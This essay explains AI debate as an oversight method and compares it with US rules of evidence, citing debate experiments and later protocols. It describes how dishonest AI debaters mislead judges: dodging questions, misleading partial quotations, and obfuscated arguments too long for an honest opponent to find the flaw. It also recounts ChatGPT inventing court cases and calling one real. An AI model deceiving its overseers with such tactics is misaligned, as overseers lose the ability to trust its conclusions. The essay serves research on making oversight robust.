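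Saved copies do make the judge's task easier in one respect. Chorn and Kovera's jurors had to understand why a tester's expectations could spoil an intelligence test, but a judge needs no scientific training to see that Alice's copies contradict each other about whether she counted 5. It is uncertain whether judges decide more accurately as a result. Barnes and colleagues found the method promising in several practical examples, but by then they were revising their rules quickly instead of making statistical comparisons.

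They also expected trouble in training. A dishonest debater would benefit if its copies agreed with one another but its opponent, another copy of the same model, could not predict them. They compared this to rock-paper-scissors between teams of two, in which teammates lose unless they choose the same move but cannot secretly agree on one. They thought this game had no stable solution, so debaters might keep changing strategy without becoming more honest.

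Questioning saved copies also can't expose a simple, consistent lie. In the example of the coin that only the debaters have seen, every copy of the dishonest debater can say "heads". An honest mistake can also go undetected, because the copies share the debater's blind spots. A court can sometimes call another witness who saw the same event from across the street, but more copies of one debater add no independent view.

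## Rules of evidence and verified quotations

Cross-examination tests evidence that the fact-finder has already heard. American federal courts also have written rules about what the fact-finder may hear. According to the historical note in the House Judiciary Committee's *Federal Rules of Evidence* (2025), the Supreme Court sent a draft to Congress in 1973, and Congress amended and enacted it in 1975. AI debate has few rules of this kind. The main one, which software applies in several experiments, is that a quotation counts as verified only if it matches the source word for word.

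### Six rules and the errors behind them

Under Rule 401, evidence is relevant if it makes any fact that matters to the case even slightly more or less probable. If prosecutors accuse a man called Cole of shooting a neighbour, his receipt for the type of gun used passes this test, although many innocent people own such guns. His taste in music fails the test, and excluding it stops the jury from relying on something irrelevant to his guilt.

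Rule 403 allows a judge to exclude relevant evidence if the danger of prejudice, confusion or wasted time substantially outweighs its value as proof. Suppose the other evidence leaves Cole's guilt at 50 percent, and a further fact is 1.5 times as likely if he is guilty as if he is innocent. A jury that weighs this fact correctly moves to 60 percent. If the jury treats the fact as six times as likely, it moves to 86 percent, which is further from 60 than if it had never heard the fact. If it treats the fact as twice as likely, it moves to 67 percent, which is closer to 60 than 50 is. The judge therefore has to predict how badly the jury will misread the evidence, because excluding it can cause a larger error than a slight misreading would.

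Rules 801 and 802 deal with hearsay, a statement made outside the current hearing that a party offers as proof of what the statement says. If a police officer testifies that Cole's friend said Cole kept a gun under his bed, nobody can ask the friend whether she saw it or only heard about it. The rules exclude such statements unless an exception applies.

Rule 901 requires authentication. A party that offers a text message from Cole must produce enough evidence for a reasonable jury to find that he sent it, which guards against forgery and mistaken identity. Rule 1002 requires the original when a party wants to prove what a document, recording or photograph contains, because a witness who recites a contract from memory might change "may" to "must". A companion rule usually allows a copy instead.

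Rule 106, the rule of completeness, covers accurate quotations that mislead because they are incomplete. Capra and Richter (2020), in *Evidentiary Irony and the Incomplete Rule of Completeness*, describe an officer who testifies that a murder defendant admitted buying the gun, but omits that the defendant also said he had sold it months before the murder. Rule 106 lets the defendant insist that the jury hear the rest of the statement at once, because the rule's drafters doubted that a correction later in the trial would undo the false impression.

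Courts apply the rule only when the omission distorts what the quoted part means, so a party can't use the rule to bring in everything else it said. In one case that Capra and Richter cite, prosecutors could use a man's admission that he owned a gun without his earlier denial, because the denial didn't change what the admission meant.

For decades the rule also had two gaps. It covered only written and recorded statements, and some courts let prosecutors block the missing part as hearsay. The hearsay exemption that lets prosecutors use a defendant's own words against him doesn't let him introduce them himself. An amendment closed both gaps. It took effect on 1 December 2023, according to Arguello (2023), *2023-24 Supplement to Evidence*.

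### Should debaters follow these rules?

In a 2020 post, O'Keefe proposed borrowing from evidence law because trials are among the few high-stakes debates that aim at truth and tightly restrict what the speakers may do. Many exclusionary rules exist because fact-finders make predictable mistakes, so the rules might serve as a record of which arguments mislead people. O'Keefe suggested training AI debaters not to make such arguments, or having a mediator remove them before the judge sees the debate.

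The two versions could fail in different ways. If training penalises a debater for one kind of appeal, the debater may learn to make the same appeal in a form that the penalty misses. A mediator can catch new forms, but may not recognise them if the debaters know much more about the subject.

A commenter asked why anyone should think the rules of evidence had evolved towards truth. The commenter suggested that the rules may have come to serve the legal system's other purposes, and that the people who changed them may have been wrong about what causes bad decisions. O'Keefe replied that truth is the rules' stated goal, and that the low bar for relevance and most of the exclusions make sense as ways of pursuing it. O'Keefe added that the system mostly pursues its other aims through other rules, such as time limits on lawsuits. O'Keefe acknowledged exceptions, such as the privilege protecting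 conversations between lawyers and clients, but noted that courts interpret privileges narrowly because they obstruct the search for truth.

The process for amending the rules gives O'Keefe some support, because federal law treats privileges as a separate kind of rule. The Supreme Court can amend most rules unless Congress intervenes, but a new rule on privileges has no force until Congress approves it by statute. The addition of Rules 413 to 415 fits the commenter's suspicion better. Congress itself added these rules in 1994 to admit evidence of a defendant's other sexual offences in sexual assault and child molestation cases. The Judicial Conference, the federal judges' policy-making body, sent different recommendations, which Congress didn't adopt.

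O'Keefe's reply also doesn't answer the commenter's second point, because people who sincerely aim at truth can misjudge what misleads a jury. The drafters of Rule 106 wanted to stop distortion but left gaps that took 48 years to close. Courts can't easily discover such mistakes because, as Freedman pointed out, nobody can usually check a verdict against the truth. Debate experiments with known answers allow this check, so researchers could run the same debates with and without a given exclusion and count the correct verdicts.

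Researchers would have to test rules of evidence for AI debate separately with each kind of judge, because the federal rules address the weaknesses of human jurors. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* reports that language models acting as judges had strong biases related to the order and length of arguments. Each judge therefore decided every debate twice, with the debaters' order swapped, and the debaters had strict word limits. The federal rules would not have suggested judging each debate twice, and a court could hardly try this with a jury.

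### Whether exclusion works

Judges often rule on evidence before the jury hears it. If jurors hear inadmissible evidence anyway, the judge usually tells them to disregard it. A 2006 meta-analysis by Nancy Steblay and colleagues combined 48 experiments on inadmissible evidence, with 8,474 participants. The evidence shifted mock jurors' verdicts toward the side it favored, and telling them to disregard it did not necessarily remove the effect. Jurors seemed to comply better when the judge gave a reason. When a lawyer objected to evidence and the judge admitted it, the dispute made the evidence more influential.

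Whether jurors disregard excluded evidence seems to depend on why it was excluded. In a 1997 experiment by Saul Kassin and Samuel Sommers, mock jurors read about a murder trial that included a secretly recorded confession. They largely ignored the recording if the judge excluded it for being hard to hear, but it still influenced them if the judge excluded it because the police had obtained it illegally. This is mildly encouraging for AI debate, where every exclusion would presumably concern truth, because a judge who sees why an argument is unreliable may be willing to disregard it.

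Legal training doesn't reliably enable judges to ignore inadmissible evidence. In a 2005 study, Andrew Wistrich, Chris Guthrie and Jeffrey Rachlinski gave judges hypothetical cases and found that they had difficulty ignoring a settlement demand or a privileged conversation. They were better at ignoring some other material, such as a confession that the police had obtained by violating the suspect's right to a lawyer. A judge who sits without a jury has to read disputed evidence to rule on it and, if they exclude it, has to decide the case without considering it.

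An AI judge can avoid being influenced by an argument it has excluded. After one copy of the judge reads the argument and excludes it, a fresh copy can decide the debate from a transcript without it. Researchers could also directly measure the excluded argument's influence by giving a third copy the full transcript and comparing the two verdicts.

The screener may still exclude the wrong things. If defendants testify, prosecutors can sometimes reveal their past convictions to cast doubt on their honesty. In *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (Furman, 2026), the committee of judges and lawyers that drafts changes to the federal rules found that many courts had misapplied the test for allowing this and admitted convictions that were inflammatory or resembled the crime charged. Higher courts seldom correct these errors, because a defendant who stays silent to keep the conviction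 out loses the right to appeal the ruling. In a debate, too, a bad exclusion could go unnoticed if debaters learn to avoid whatever the screener rejects.

### Quotations that software can check

In the New York University experiment, each debater could quote up to 250 characters per turn, so two debaters could together reveal up to 1.8 percent of an average story in each round. Michael and colleagues highlighted the verified passages in yellow on the judge's screen and listed them in story order. They chose questions that readers had marked as needing more than a sentence or two of context, so that a single quotation would not be enough to answer them.

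This check serves the purposes of both Rule 901 and Rule 1002. The software holds the original and compares the quotation with it, so no witness has to vouch for either.

In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, the software marks quotations that match the text exactly as verified and all others as unverified, and the experimenters tell the judge to trust only verified quotations. The judge therefore still sees altered quotations, labeled as unverified. This is closer to telling jurors to disregard evidence than to excluding it. Language models may follow such instructions better than jurors do, but deleting altered quotations would avoid relying on the judge to ignore them.

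### A genuine quotation that misleads

Suppose two debaters disagree about who damaged an airlock in a science fiction story. One says Mara, the ship's engineer, did it and quotes her as saying "I sabotaged the airlock." The software confirms that these words appear in the story. But Mara's full sentence, spoken to a stowaway, is "If I told them I sabotaged the airlock, they would stop looking for you."

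The opponent can quote the full sentence in 72 characters, well within the limit, and it no longer looks like a confession. In some ways this right to reply is broader than Rule 106, because a debater can quote any part of the story without persuading anyone that fairness requires it, and no hearsay rule prevents it. Before 2023, the murder defendant in Capra and Richter's example was much worse off in a court that refused to let the jury hear the rest of his statement. He could have testified that he had sold the gun, but the prosecution could then have cross-examined him and perhaps revealed his past convictions.

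The right to reply is weaker than Rule 106 on timing. In the New York University debates, both sides wrote their opening statements at the same time, so nobody could correct a misleading quotation until the second round. A judge who stopped after the first round would never see the correction. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, the debaters wrote simultaneously in each of three rounds, so neither side could answer a quotation from the last round. Banning new quotations in that round would be a simple remedy. The software could also display the whole sentence around every quotation, which would have exposed the trick with Mara's words immediately.

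The opponent must also use its own limited space to supply the missing part of a quotation, whereas Rule 106 lets a party make its adversary present it. A dishonest debater could quote several misleading fragments in one turn and leave the honest debater with room only to correct them. The honest debater would also have to notice what was missing, and honest debaters in New York sometimes missed important evidence.

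Neither rule helps much when the missing context is spread across the whole source. Suppose Mara shouts "I never trusted him" at the captain during a quarrel, but in a dozen other scenes she lends him money, follows his orders and tells him her secrets. No single passage supplies the missing context. The honest debater can quote three or four of these scenes, and the dishonest one can answer with the same number of Mara's complaints. Rule 106 wouldn't apply either, because it allows a statement to be completed but doesn't let in a full history of someone's behavior. In a story about a long friendship, acts may well be so closely connected that showing one without the others would mislead, though Capra and Richter report that Wigmore defended this limit on the ground that such connections are rare.

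### Invented cases and faked recordings

In *Mata v. Avianca*, a passenger sued an airline over an injury, and his lawyers filed a brief citing court decisions that ChatGPT had made up. One of his lawyers had asked ChatGPT whether a case was real, and the reply was yes. The airline's lawyers couldn't find the cases. In June 2023 a federal judge in New York fined the passenger's lawyers and their firm $5,000.

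The rules of evidence don't cover such citations, because a brief's legal authorities are not evidence. But checking that a decision exists is much like checking a quotation, and anyone with a legal database can do it. Lawyers and people representing themselves still file invented cases. *From Process to Evidence* (Williams, 2026) reports that a database had logged over 2,293 such incidents. That number includes only the incidents that somebody caught, and it doesn't show what share of AI-written filings contain an invented case. New York's court system now has a model rule, which individual judges may adopt, that requires anyone who files a document written with AI to make sure it contains no fictitious cases. Debate software checks every quotation automatically, so the check doesn't depend on a busy lawyer's diligence.

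Photographs and recordings are harder to check, because a court often has no trusted original to compare them with. *Proof Is Becoming a Subscription* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a federal case in Texas in which an informant gave the government fabricated audiovisual material that led to an indictment. The government later had the case dismissed. Nobody has established that AI produced the material, and nothing in the public record suggests that a forensic examination exposed the fabrication.

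The advisory committee has drafted a Rule 901(c) for such disputes. A party that calls an item an AI fabrication would first have to produce evidence for that claim. The other side would then have to convince the judge that the item is more likely than not authentic, a higher standard than Rule 901 normally sets. The first requirement would protect genuine recordings from baseless accusations, which addresses a version of Frankel's concern about advocates who discredit the truth. The committee has not adopted the draft, partly because the problem still seems rare. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Warns Courts May Have No Reliable Way to Spot AI Deepfake* (2026) reports that only 15 of 931 surveyed judges had faced a deepfake challenge. Brinsa notes that such a survey can't count fakes that nobody questioned.

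A separate proposal, Rule 707, concerns evidence that everyone agrees came from a machine, such as a facial recognition match. An expert who relies on such a program must already meet the reliability standards that federal courts have applied to experts since *Daubert*. A party might avoid those standards by calling a technician who only ran the program, so Rule 707 would apply them to the output itself.

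The committee published the proposal in August 2025. It heard testimony at two hearings and received more than 70 written comments, according to the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules' *Meeting Agenda* (2026). Some commenters thought a rule premature, while others, including the American Civil Liberties Union, said courts already faced the problem. In May 2026 the committee narrowed the text from all machine-generated evidence to AI and added that the party offering it would ordinarily need an expert. It then postponed the revised draft for further study. By early November, Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* described officials as "inching toward mothballing" the effort to write evidence rules for AI. Neither Rule 707 nor Rule 901(c) is in force.

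Furman urges caution about AI output partly because an AI process cannot be cross-examined. That isn't true of every AI system, since Barnes and colleagues let an opponent question a saved copy of a debater. Consistent answers wouldn't prove that the system is accurate, though. In exceptional cases, the revised Rule 707 would accept other proof, such as validation tests that show a low error rate. Developers can test a facial recognition program this way because they can collect photographs of people whose identities they know. No comparable test exists for a debater's answers to questions nobody else can answer, although researchers can still measure its accuracy on easier ones.

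### From the words to the conclusion

The committee's drafts treat an item's authenticity and its reliability as separate questions, and require much less proof of authenticity. A printout can be exactly what the program produced and still be wrong. Williams draws a related distinction between two kinds of error in documents written with AI. A reviewer can catch an invented case or a misquoted source by checking the record, but has to redo the research to discover that a controlling precedent is missing, because nothing in the document shows the omission. Quotation checks in debate catch invented and misquoted material, but leave omissions for an opponent who has read the whole source to find.

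Even if an opponent supplies every missing word, the judge may still not know what the quotation proves. Once both debaters have quoted Mara in full, the judge knows that she offered to confess in order to protect a stowaway. She might have been offering to take the blame for something she hadn't done, or to admit something she had. Both readings fit the verified sentence, and the software can't show which is right.

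## The physics debates and the problem of obfuscated arguments

The OpenAI researchers who tested debate on people in 2019 and 2020 chose physics puzzles, so their debaters had to explain an unfamiliar subject to the judges. In a debate about a story, debaters can settle many disputes by quoting it. The researchers fixed most of the problems they met, but they found no fix for false arguments so long that even an honest expert couldn't find the mistake.

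### Ice cubes and evasive experts

The puzzles came from a book called *Thinking Physics*. In one, an ice cube with a large air bubble inside floats in water, and the question is whether the water level rises, falls or stays the same when the ice melts. It stays the same, because floating ice pushes aside its own weight of water and melts into that same amount. Smart, attentive people often get such questions wrong, but the debaters knew the answers and the reasons for them. Barnes and colleagues had trouble with a question about the odd behaviour of Slinky springs, because the debaters could see what happens in videos but couldn't explain why.

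The researchers first planned to have online workers judge free-text debates, and to compare the workers' accuracy with and without a debate. They abandoned this plan partly because debates failed even when clever, motivated judges spent about an hour on them. In theory, honesty should have a systematic advantage, so they wanted an effect that was obvious without statistics. They set a target of more than 90 percent correct verdicts after at most ten minutes of reading.

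Dishonest debaters often escaped difficult questions by not answering them. In one debate about melting ice, the honest debater asked whether the result would change if the ice were denser in some places than in others. The dishonest debater pretended not to understand and asked a new question. The researchers responded by fixing the structure of the debates. Each debater made a few short claims, the opponent objected to some of them, and the next round was about a single disputed claim. Whoever won the last and narrowest round won the debate.

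Barnes and Christiano list further tricks and the rule they added for each. A dishonest debater could make several true claims that together suggested something false. The honest debater had to attack a single claim, but each one was true, so the researchers let debaters also dispute whether the claims together supported the answer. To counter ambiguous wording, they let debaters question saved copies of each other. A dishonest debater could also keep the debate from ending by returning to the same question, so they deducted a small part of a debater's score for choosing the next topic.

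Debates about probabilities needed a new scoring rule. Suppose a statement has a 98 percent chance of being true, and a dishonest debater puts it at 99.99 percent. If the debater whose forecast is closer to the outcome wins, the dishonest one wins 98 debates in 100. Under the new rule, debaters were scored on the probability they had given the right answer. The overconfident debater gains very little 98 times, loses heavily twice, and does worse on average. A rule like this would also discourage the inflated confidence that Prasad and Nguyen found in language models.

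### A flaw that neither side can find

None of these rules stopped what Barnes and Christiano call an obfuscated argument. Both debaters know that its conclusion is false, and it has these features:

- A small number of wrong steps make the whole argument invalid.
- The argument is so long that a simple search is unlikely to come across a wrong step.
- Neither debater knows where the wrong steps are, so the honest debater can only say that each step has a small chance of being wrong.

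The tactic also works only if the honest side cannot convince the judge that any flaw in its own argument would be easy to find.

Barnes and Christiano illustrate this with RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that is the product of two secret primes. Suppose the debate is about whether it is prime. Bob, who is honest, runs a standard test that shows, without finding the number's factors, that it is composite. He defends the test with a proof in two steps: a certain lemma is true, and if it is true, the test never classifies a prime as composite.

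Alice, who is dishonest, says that the number is prime. If it weren't, it would have a prime factor no larger than its square root. She picks a number X below the square root and claims that no prime factor lies below X and that none lies between X and the square root. (This slightly tidies the original example.) Exactly one of her claims is false, and both debaters know it. To say which, Bob would have to narrow down where the factor is, and a widely used encryption system relies on nobody being able to do that efficiently. He can only reply that one of her steps must be wrong because his own proof is right, and Alice says the same about his proof.

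If Bob guesses which half to attack, Alice splits that half in two and makes the same kind of claim about each part. After 20 rounds, her full argument would contain about a million claims, one of them false. If she splits the ranges so that each half is equally likely to contain the factor, Bob's guesses will lead to the false claim about once in a million debates. When the debate was about counting primes below 100, Bob could always pick the right half because he knew the true counts.

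Barnes and Christiano don't think this particular example would make a real debate fail, because a judge could learn that checking a short proof is much easier than factoring a huge number. The judge would then count it in Bob's favour if Alice couldn't find a mistake in his proof, but would give little weight to Bob's failure to find her mistake.

The physics arguments gave the judge no such clue. The dishonest debater builds one by starting with a related statement that sounds like something an honest expert would say. The statement should probably be true if the debater's answer is right and have about a 50 percent chance of being true if the answer is wrong. The debater asserts it, argues that it supports the answer, and repeats the process.

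Barnes and Christiano show with formal logic how well this hides the error. Alice wants to prove a false conclusion, F. She picks a statement, A, that neither debater can settle, and asserts both "A" and "if A, then F". If A is false, the first assertion is wrong, and if A is true, the second is. She then supports each assertion in the same way, using new statements that nobody can settle. She has four claims after two rounds and 1,024 after ten, with exactly one false each time.

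Honest arguments about physics can be just as long. When Barnes and Christiano wrote out two of them for comparison, one had about 30 steps before they had expanded even half of it. At the final steps, the two debaters' estimates differed by at most about four percentage points, 100 percent against 96. Such small differences matter in a long argument. If 30 independent steps each have a 96 percent chance of being right, the chance that all of them are right is only 29 percent.

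In both cases, therefore, the judge hears one debater say that the argument is sound and the other say that it contains an error somewhere but can't point to it. Every step the judge checks in the honest argument is right, and so is nearly every step in the dishonest one. A judge who accepts any argument in which nobody can find a flaw will accept Alice's, but a stricter standard would also reject honest arguments of the same length.

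A reader suggested that the honest debater should start a new debate about whether the argument is obfuscated. Barnes agreed that this was the obvious next step but doubted that the honest debater could always justify the suspicion. An expert who has worked through many physics problems may only be able to say that one approach feels clean and another messy.

This finding comes from one small team, which could construct such arguments for every physics question it was studying but had not systematically tested whether other experts could find the flaws. Serious obfuscation did not arise in the New York University debates, perhaps because a false claim about a story often contradicts a passage that the opponent can quote.

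### What happens to the 2018 theorem

Irving and colleagues' theorem applies to debaters with unlimited computing power. Such debaters could factor RSA-2048, so Bob would always attack the flawed half, and Alice's argument would fail in the last round. A judge who sees only one path through a tree of claims can trust the whole tree only if someone could steer that path towards any flaw.

Nobody expected real debaters to have unlimited computing power, but the researchers hoped that an AI could use its own concepts to navigate an argument that would be impossibly long in human terms, and unpack only the parts in dispute. Barnes and Christiano now think this was too optimistic. They write that if the debaters have realistic computing power, the judge can trust only conclusions in a class called MA. This class resembles NP, the class of the wedding problem, except that the checker may use random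 numbers and needs to be right only most of the time. This means, roughly, that the honest debater must be able to produce the whole proof.

That excludes much of what experts know. They can be 90 percent sure of many answers without being able to write out, in a reasonable time, an argument that a layperson could check step by step. Barnes gave Filan (2021) the example of an AI that trusts a rule of thumb because it had worked throughout the training data. To check that it had, the debaters would have to go through the data again.

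Barnes and Christiano concluded that debate could still verify arguments that are small enough to search, or robust enough to be wrong only if they contain many flaws. Later theorists worked on both possibilities.

### Arguments short enough to write out

In doubly-efficient debate, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues introduced in 2023, Alice writes out her whole argument in steps that a person could judge, and Bob points to one wrong step. Obfuscation fails because Bob can check every step himself. In the RSA example, Alice could never write out her argument, because she would have to rule out every possible factor up to a 309-digit number, while Bob could easily write out the calculation for his test.

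The honest debater needs only slightly more computing power than it takes to carry out the argument, even if the dishonest one has unlimited power. The number of human judgments stays fixed no matter how long the argument is. One intended use is drafting laws and contracts, where a misplaced comma can cost millions and it is too expensive to have experts read every training example.

The method can also handle questions on which people disagree. Suppose Alice reviews the research on whether caffeine helps students learn. She leaves out one study and estimates that 75 percent of people would say it has a clear flaw. If Bob objects, the judge asks a group of human raters. Alice wins if the share who see a flaw is close enough to 75 percent. For this to work, small errors in her estimates must not add up to a different conclusion. The number of human judgments needed grows with the square of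 the argument's sensitivity to such errors.

The main limitation is that a written argument of manageable length has to exist. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, a 2024 post, considers an AI that takes a short route to an answer by using concepts that people don't share. Suppose its reasoning has 1,000 steps, and a person would need 1,000 smaller steps to check each one. Writing everything out takes a million steps. If Bob picks one of the first 1,000 steps and Alice expands only that one, the debate needs 2,000. But Bob then has to know which step to pick, so obfuscation is possible again.

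The post suggests that Bob could expose Alice's ignorance with a puzzle of his own. In the RSA example, he multiplies two primes he has chosen and asks a fresh copy of Alice whether the product has a factor in a certain range. If she confidently gives the wrong answer, he has shown that she can't tell. For some problems, however, nobody can make a puzzle together with its solution. A reader pointed out that the copy could also say "I don't know". The reply in the comments was that nobody knew how to make this protocol work, but a better one was on the way.

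### Bets instead of objections

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) changes Bob's task from finding the flaw to estimating probabilities. Alice, the prover, divides her claim into smaller ones, and Bob, the estimator, says how likely each is to be true. Alice then chooses one of his estimates and says whether it is too high or too low, and the debate continues with that smaller claim. She gains if she is right and loses if she is wrong, and Bob's score is the opposite of hers. In the middle rounds, the score depends on whether Bob's new estimates are consistent with his earlier ones. A human judgment settles the last round.

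Suppose Alice divides the possible factors of RSA-2048 into ten ranges and claims that each contains no factor. Bob gives each claim a 90 percent chance of being true and adds that exactly one is false. For simplicity, assume someone can then reveal the truth about one range. If Alice picks a range and says that 90 percent is too low, she gains 10 points if the range has no factor and loses 90 if it has one. If she is guessing, she will pick a range without a factor nine times in ten, so on average she gains nothing. Alice's argument fails even though neither debater has found the false claim.

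If Alice is honest and knows the truth about every smaller claim, she can profit from Bob's errors. The stakes rise each round, so her gain when she finally catches him outweighs her earlier losses.

This protection has a drawback, because Bob can attack a sound argument in the same way. Suppose Alice's true conclusion depends on ten steps, all correct. Bob again gives each step a 90 percent chance of being correct and says that exactly one is wrong. He is completely wrong about the conclusion but only ten percentage points off on any single step. With 100 steps, he would be only one point off, and Alice can win very little from such small errors.

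The theorem therefore requires Alice's argument to be stable. For example, if the agreed limit, ρ (rho), is 4 and no step has more than a 1 percent chance of being wrong, the conclusion may have at most a 4 percent chance of being wrong. A less stable argument can lose even if it is correct. Brown-Cohen and colleagues regard this as erring on the side of safety, because the protocol can't separate true arguments from false ones when both are unstable. They compare Bob to a code reviewer who can't find a bug but still asks for tests before believing that the program works.

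The guarantee also requires Alice to know the answer to every smaller claim and Bob to have somewhat more computing power than she does. The extra power Bob needs grows exponentially with the number of claims per round, so each claim must be divided into only a few smaller ones. The guarantee applies only on average over many questions. Bob's best strategy depends on Alice's, so the researchers recommend updating Bob several times during training for each update to Alice. Even then, the reward for honesty may be small. With a limit of 4 and three levels of claims, an honest Alice is sure of only 1/256 of the largest stake.

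The proof in an earlier preprint defined stability incorrectly. The last three authors, Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun, found and fixed the mistake, and the corrected version dates from July 2026.

### Whether the 2025 result should change minds

*Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025) presented the result to other researchers, and Barnes replied in the comments. She admired the technical work but didn't think it should be "a substantial update" on whether obfuscated arguments are a problem for methods that break questions into parts. She also found the paper's title a little misleading.

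Irving agreed. The post had already acknowledged that the paper leaves open whether most questions have stable arguments in practice. Irving added that experiments since 2020 had been too weak to detect obfuscation, and hoped for more studies with people and for datasets designed to provoke obfuscation.

Jacob Pfau, another researcher, asked why the result shouldn't change people's views. He argued that it showed Bob can beat obfuscated arguments, so the remaining danger was that honest debaters would lose, rather than that dishonest ones would win. Barnes answered that she had always understood the problem that way. Ignoring every argument that might be obfuscated would stop the obfuscated ones, she said, but the difficulty is to stop them without also rejecting honest arguments that look the same. She thought the new protocol didn't solve the examples in the original post.

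Her position is consistent with what she and Christiano wrote in 2020, when they already expected robust arguments to be safe. The 2025 theorem makes that idea precise and supplies rules that reward honesty, but it doesn't show how many important questions have robust arguments.

Barnes sees two reasons for hope. The first is that obfuscation may be rare in practice, and she thinks her own honest debaters might have done better with more independent lines of evidence. The second is that someone might design a protocol that detects when debaters would know where a flaw was if there was one. Mathematicians who can quickly tell whether a lemma is right could then defend a long proof, but Alice could not defend her claims about factors.

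### Random checks of robust arguments

In 2026, Li and colleagues published a simpler protocol for the same class of problems. Alice divides her claim into smaller ones and says which of them are true. If Bob shows that her conclusion is too sensitive to mistakes in those answers, she loses at once. Otherwise, he picks one of the smaller claims to examine next. A human judges the last claim.

In the earlier example of a claim that needs the support of most of 99 papers, suppose Alice says that 66 support it when at most 49 do. At least 17 of her 66 papers then don't support the claim, so checking one at random would expose her at least one time in four. Checking ten different papers would miss all the unsupportive ones only about 4 percent of the time.

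If she says that only 50 papers support the claim, Bob might have to check all 50. He instead points out how narrow her majority is, and she loses. She would also lose if exactly 50 papers did support the claim, so she needs a better argument even when she is right.

The difference grows when each smaller claim depends on further ones. The table shows Bob's worst-case chance of catching a lie in one debate if each claim depends on 99 others, through three levels.

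| What Alice relies on | Chance of picking a false claim at one level | Chance of reaching one after three levels |
|---|---|---|
| 66 of 99, with 50 needed | 1 in 4 | 1 in 64 |
| 50 of 99, with 50 needed | 1 in 50 | 1 in 125,000 |
| All 99 needed | 1 in 99 | 1 in 970,299 |

The whole tree has 99 cubed, or 970,299, claims at the bottom. With two-thirds majorities throughout, the number of debates needed depends on 4 cubed, or 64. About 300 debates would catch a lie 99 percent of the time, and each would end with one human judgment. Doubly-efficient debate would need only one human judgment here, but the debaters would have to work through the whole tree.

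The new protocol also gives stronger guarantees than prover-estimator debate. They hold for every question instead of on average. Honesty is each debater's best strategy whatever the other does, which should make training more stable. But an honest Alice must still be able to find a robust argument and answer all the claims in it.

Bob is now more like an auditor than an opposing advocate, unlike the critic in the 2018 proposal. He has to understand the structure of Alice's argument well enough to sample from it, but he doesn't need to know which of her answers are wrong. *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) goes further and has a single AI prove its answer to the judge. According to Li and colleagues, one version works without an opponent to find flaws when the conclusion would survive errors in a small fraction of the human judgments behind it, although the whole calculation has to be fixed in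 advance.

### What remains unsolved

Debaters may be unable to find a robust argument for some true claims. A mathematical proof, for instance, usually fails if any one step is wrong. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest requiring mathematical proofs that a program such as Lean can check, and using debate for conclusions that depend on many uncertain pieces of evidence.

Brown-Cohen and Irving report that a stable argument exists whenever enough independent pieces of evidence support the claims it rests on. But somebody has to know that the pieces are independent. Ten studies that rely on the same faulty survey may look like ten reasons to believe a conclusion, but the survey's flaws would undermine them all. Whether human judges can recognise such shared dependence is an open question.

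Li and colleagues also prove a limit for fragile arguments that applies to any protocol that treats human judgment as a black box, meaning that participants can ask how a person would judge a particular claim but can't use any knowledge of how people reach their judgments. The proof assumes the judge has an honest Bob and the full tree of claims, and it counts both the judgments Bob predicts for himself and those the judge asks for. If the sensitivity is 4 at each of three levels, being right 90 percent of the time takes at least 52 judgments. If all 99 claims are essential at each level, it takes more than 776,000. With fewer judgments, a false argument could differ from a true one only in places that nobody has checked.

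Computer scientists have overcome similar limits for ordinary programs by using the program's code as well as its answers. Li and colleagues think this approach is implausible for human judgment, since it would essentially mean reading the code that implements that judgment. They leave open whether a weaker assumption about human judgment would help, or whether Bob could gain an advantage from being able to solve the same problems as Alice.

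## Complexity as a tactic and an obstacle in large trials

Barnes and Christiano worried about arguments so long that an honest expert can know the conclusion is false and still fail to find the mistake. Large lawsuits seem a good place to look for real examples, because the evidence can run to hundreds of thousands of pages. But complexity also makes a case expensive to fight and can leave jurors unable to follow the evidence. These problems can arise even when the case contains no hidden mistake, and solving them doesn't necessarily help anyone find one.

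### Making the opponent spend

In American civil cases, a process called discovery lets each side demand documents from the other and question witnesses under oath before trial. Discovery is supposed to prevent surprises at trial, but a rich party can also use it to burden an opponent, because a request for every document about a product takes minutes to write and may take months to answer.

In *Haines v. Liggett Group* (1993), a federal judge in New Jersey quoted a memo by a lawyer for the tobacco company R.J. Reynolds. The lawyer wrote that the company's aggressive approach to discovery made smokers' lawsuits extremely expensive for the lawyers who brought them, especially those who practised alone. Paraphrasing General Patton, he said the company had won not by spending all its own money but "by making that other son of a bitch spend all of his." The plaintiff's law firm in *Haines* asked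 to withdraw from the case because of the cost, and the judge refused.

Suppose a smoker suing a tobacco company has a 20 percent chance of winning $2 million, and a lawyer will pay the costs in return for a third of the award. The lawyer would receive about $133,000 on average, so the case is worth taking if discovery costs $50,000 but not if it costs $200,000. At the higher cost, the company wins without confusing a judge or hiding a flaw, and nobody learns whether the claim was sound.

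Most lawsuits cost far less than large trials. Emery Lee and Thomas Willging surveyed lawyers in recently closed federal civil cases for the Federal Judicial Center in 2009. The median cost of the whole case, including lawyers' fees, was $15,000 for plaintiffs and $20,000 for defendants. Discovery, which was only part of that cost, came to a median of 1.6 percent of the amount at stake according to plaintiffs' lawyers and 3.3 percent according to defendants' lawyers. The survey could not include people who decided not to sue because they expected to be outspent.

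In AI debate, the corresponding resource is computing power. Developers can give both debaters the same amount, whereas courts cannot equalise litigants' resources. Equal computing power still favours a debater whose claims take little computation to make and much more to check. The 2018 rules limit this tactic because a debater can win by refuting a single point, so making twenty doubtful claims gives the opponent twenty chances to win. This helps little, though, if checking even one claim takes more computing power than the opponent has.

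### Whether jurors can follow the evidence

Two American appeals courts disagreed within a year about whether a civil case can be too complex for a jury. In *In re U.S. Financial Securities Litigation* (1979), the Ninth Circuit refused to recognise an exception for complex cases to the constitutional right to a jury. It held that lawyers are responsible for making their evidence understandable, and it doubted that one judge would understand more than jurors working together.

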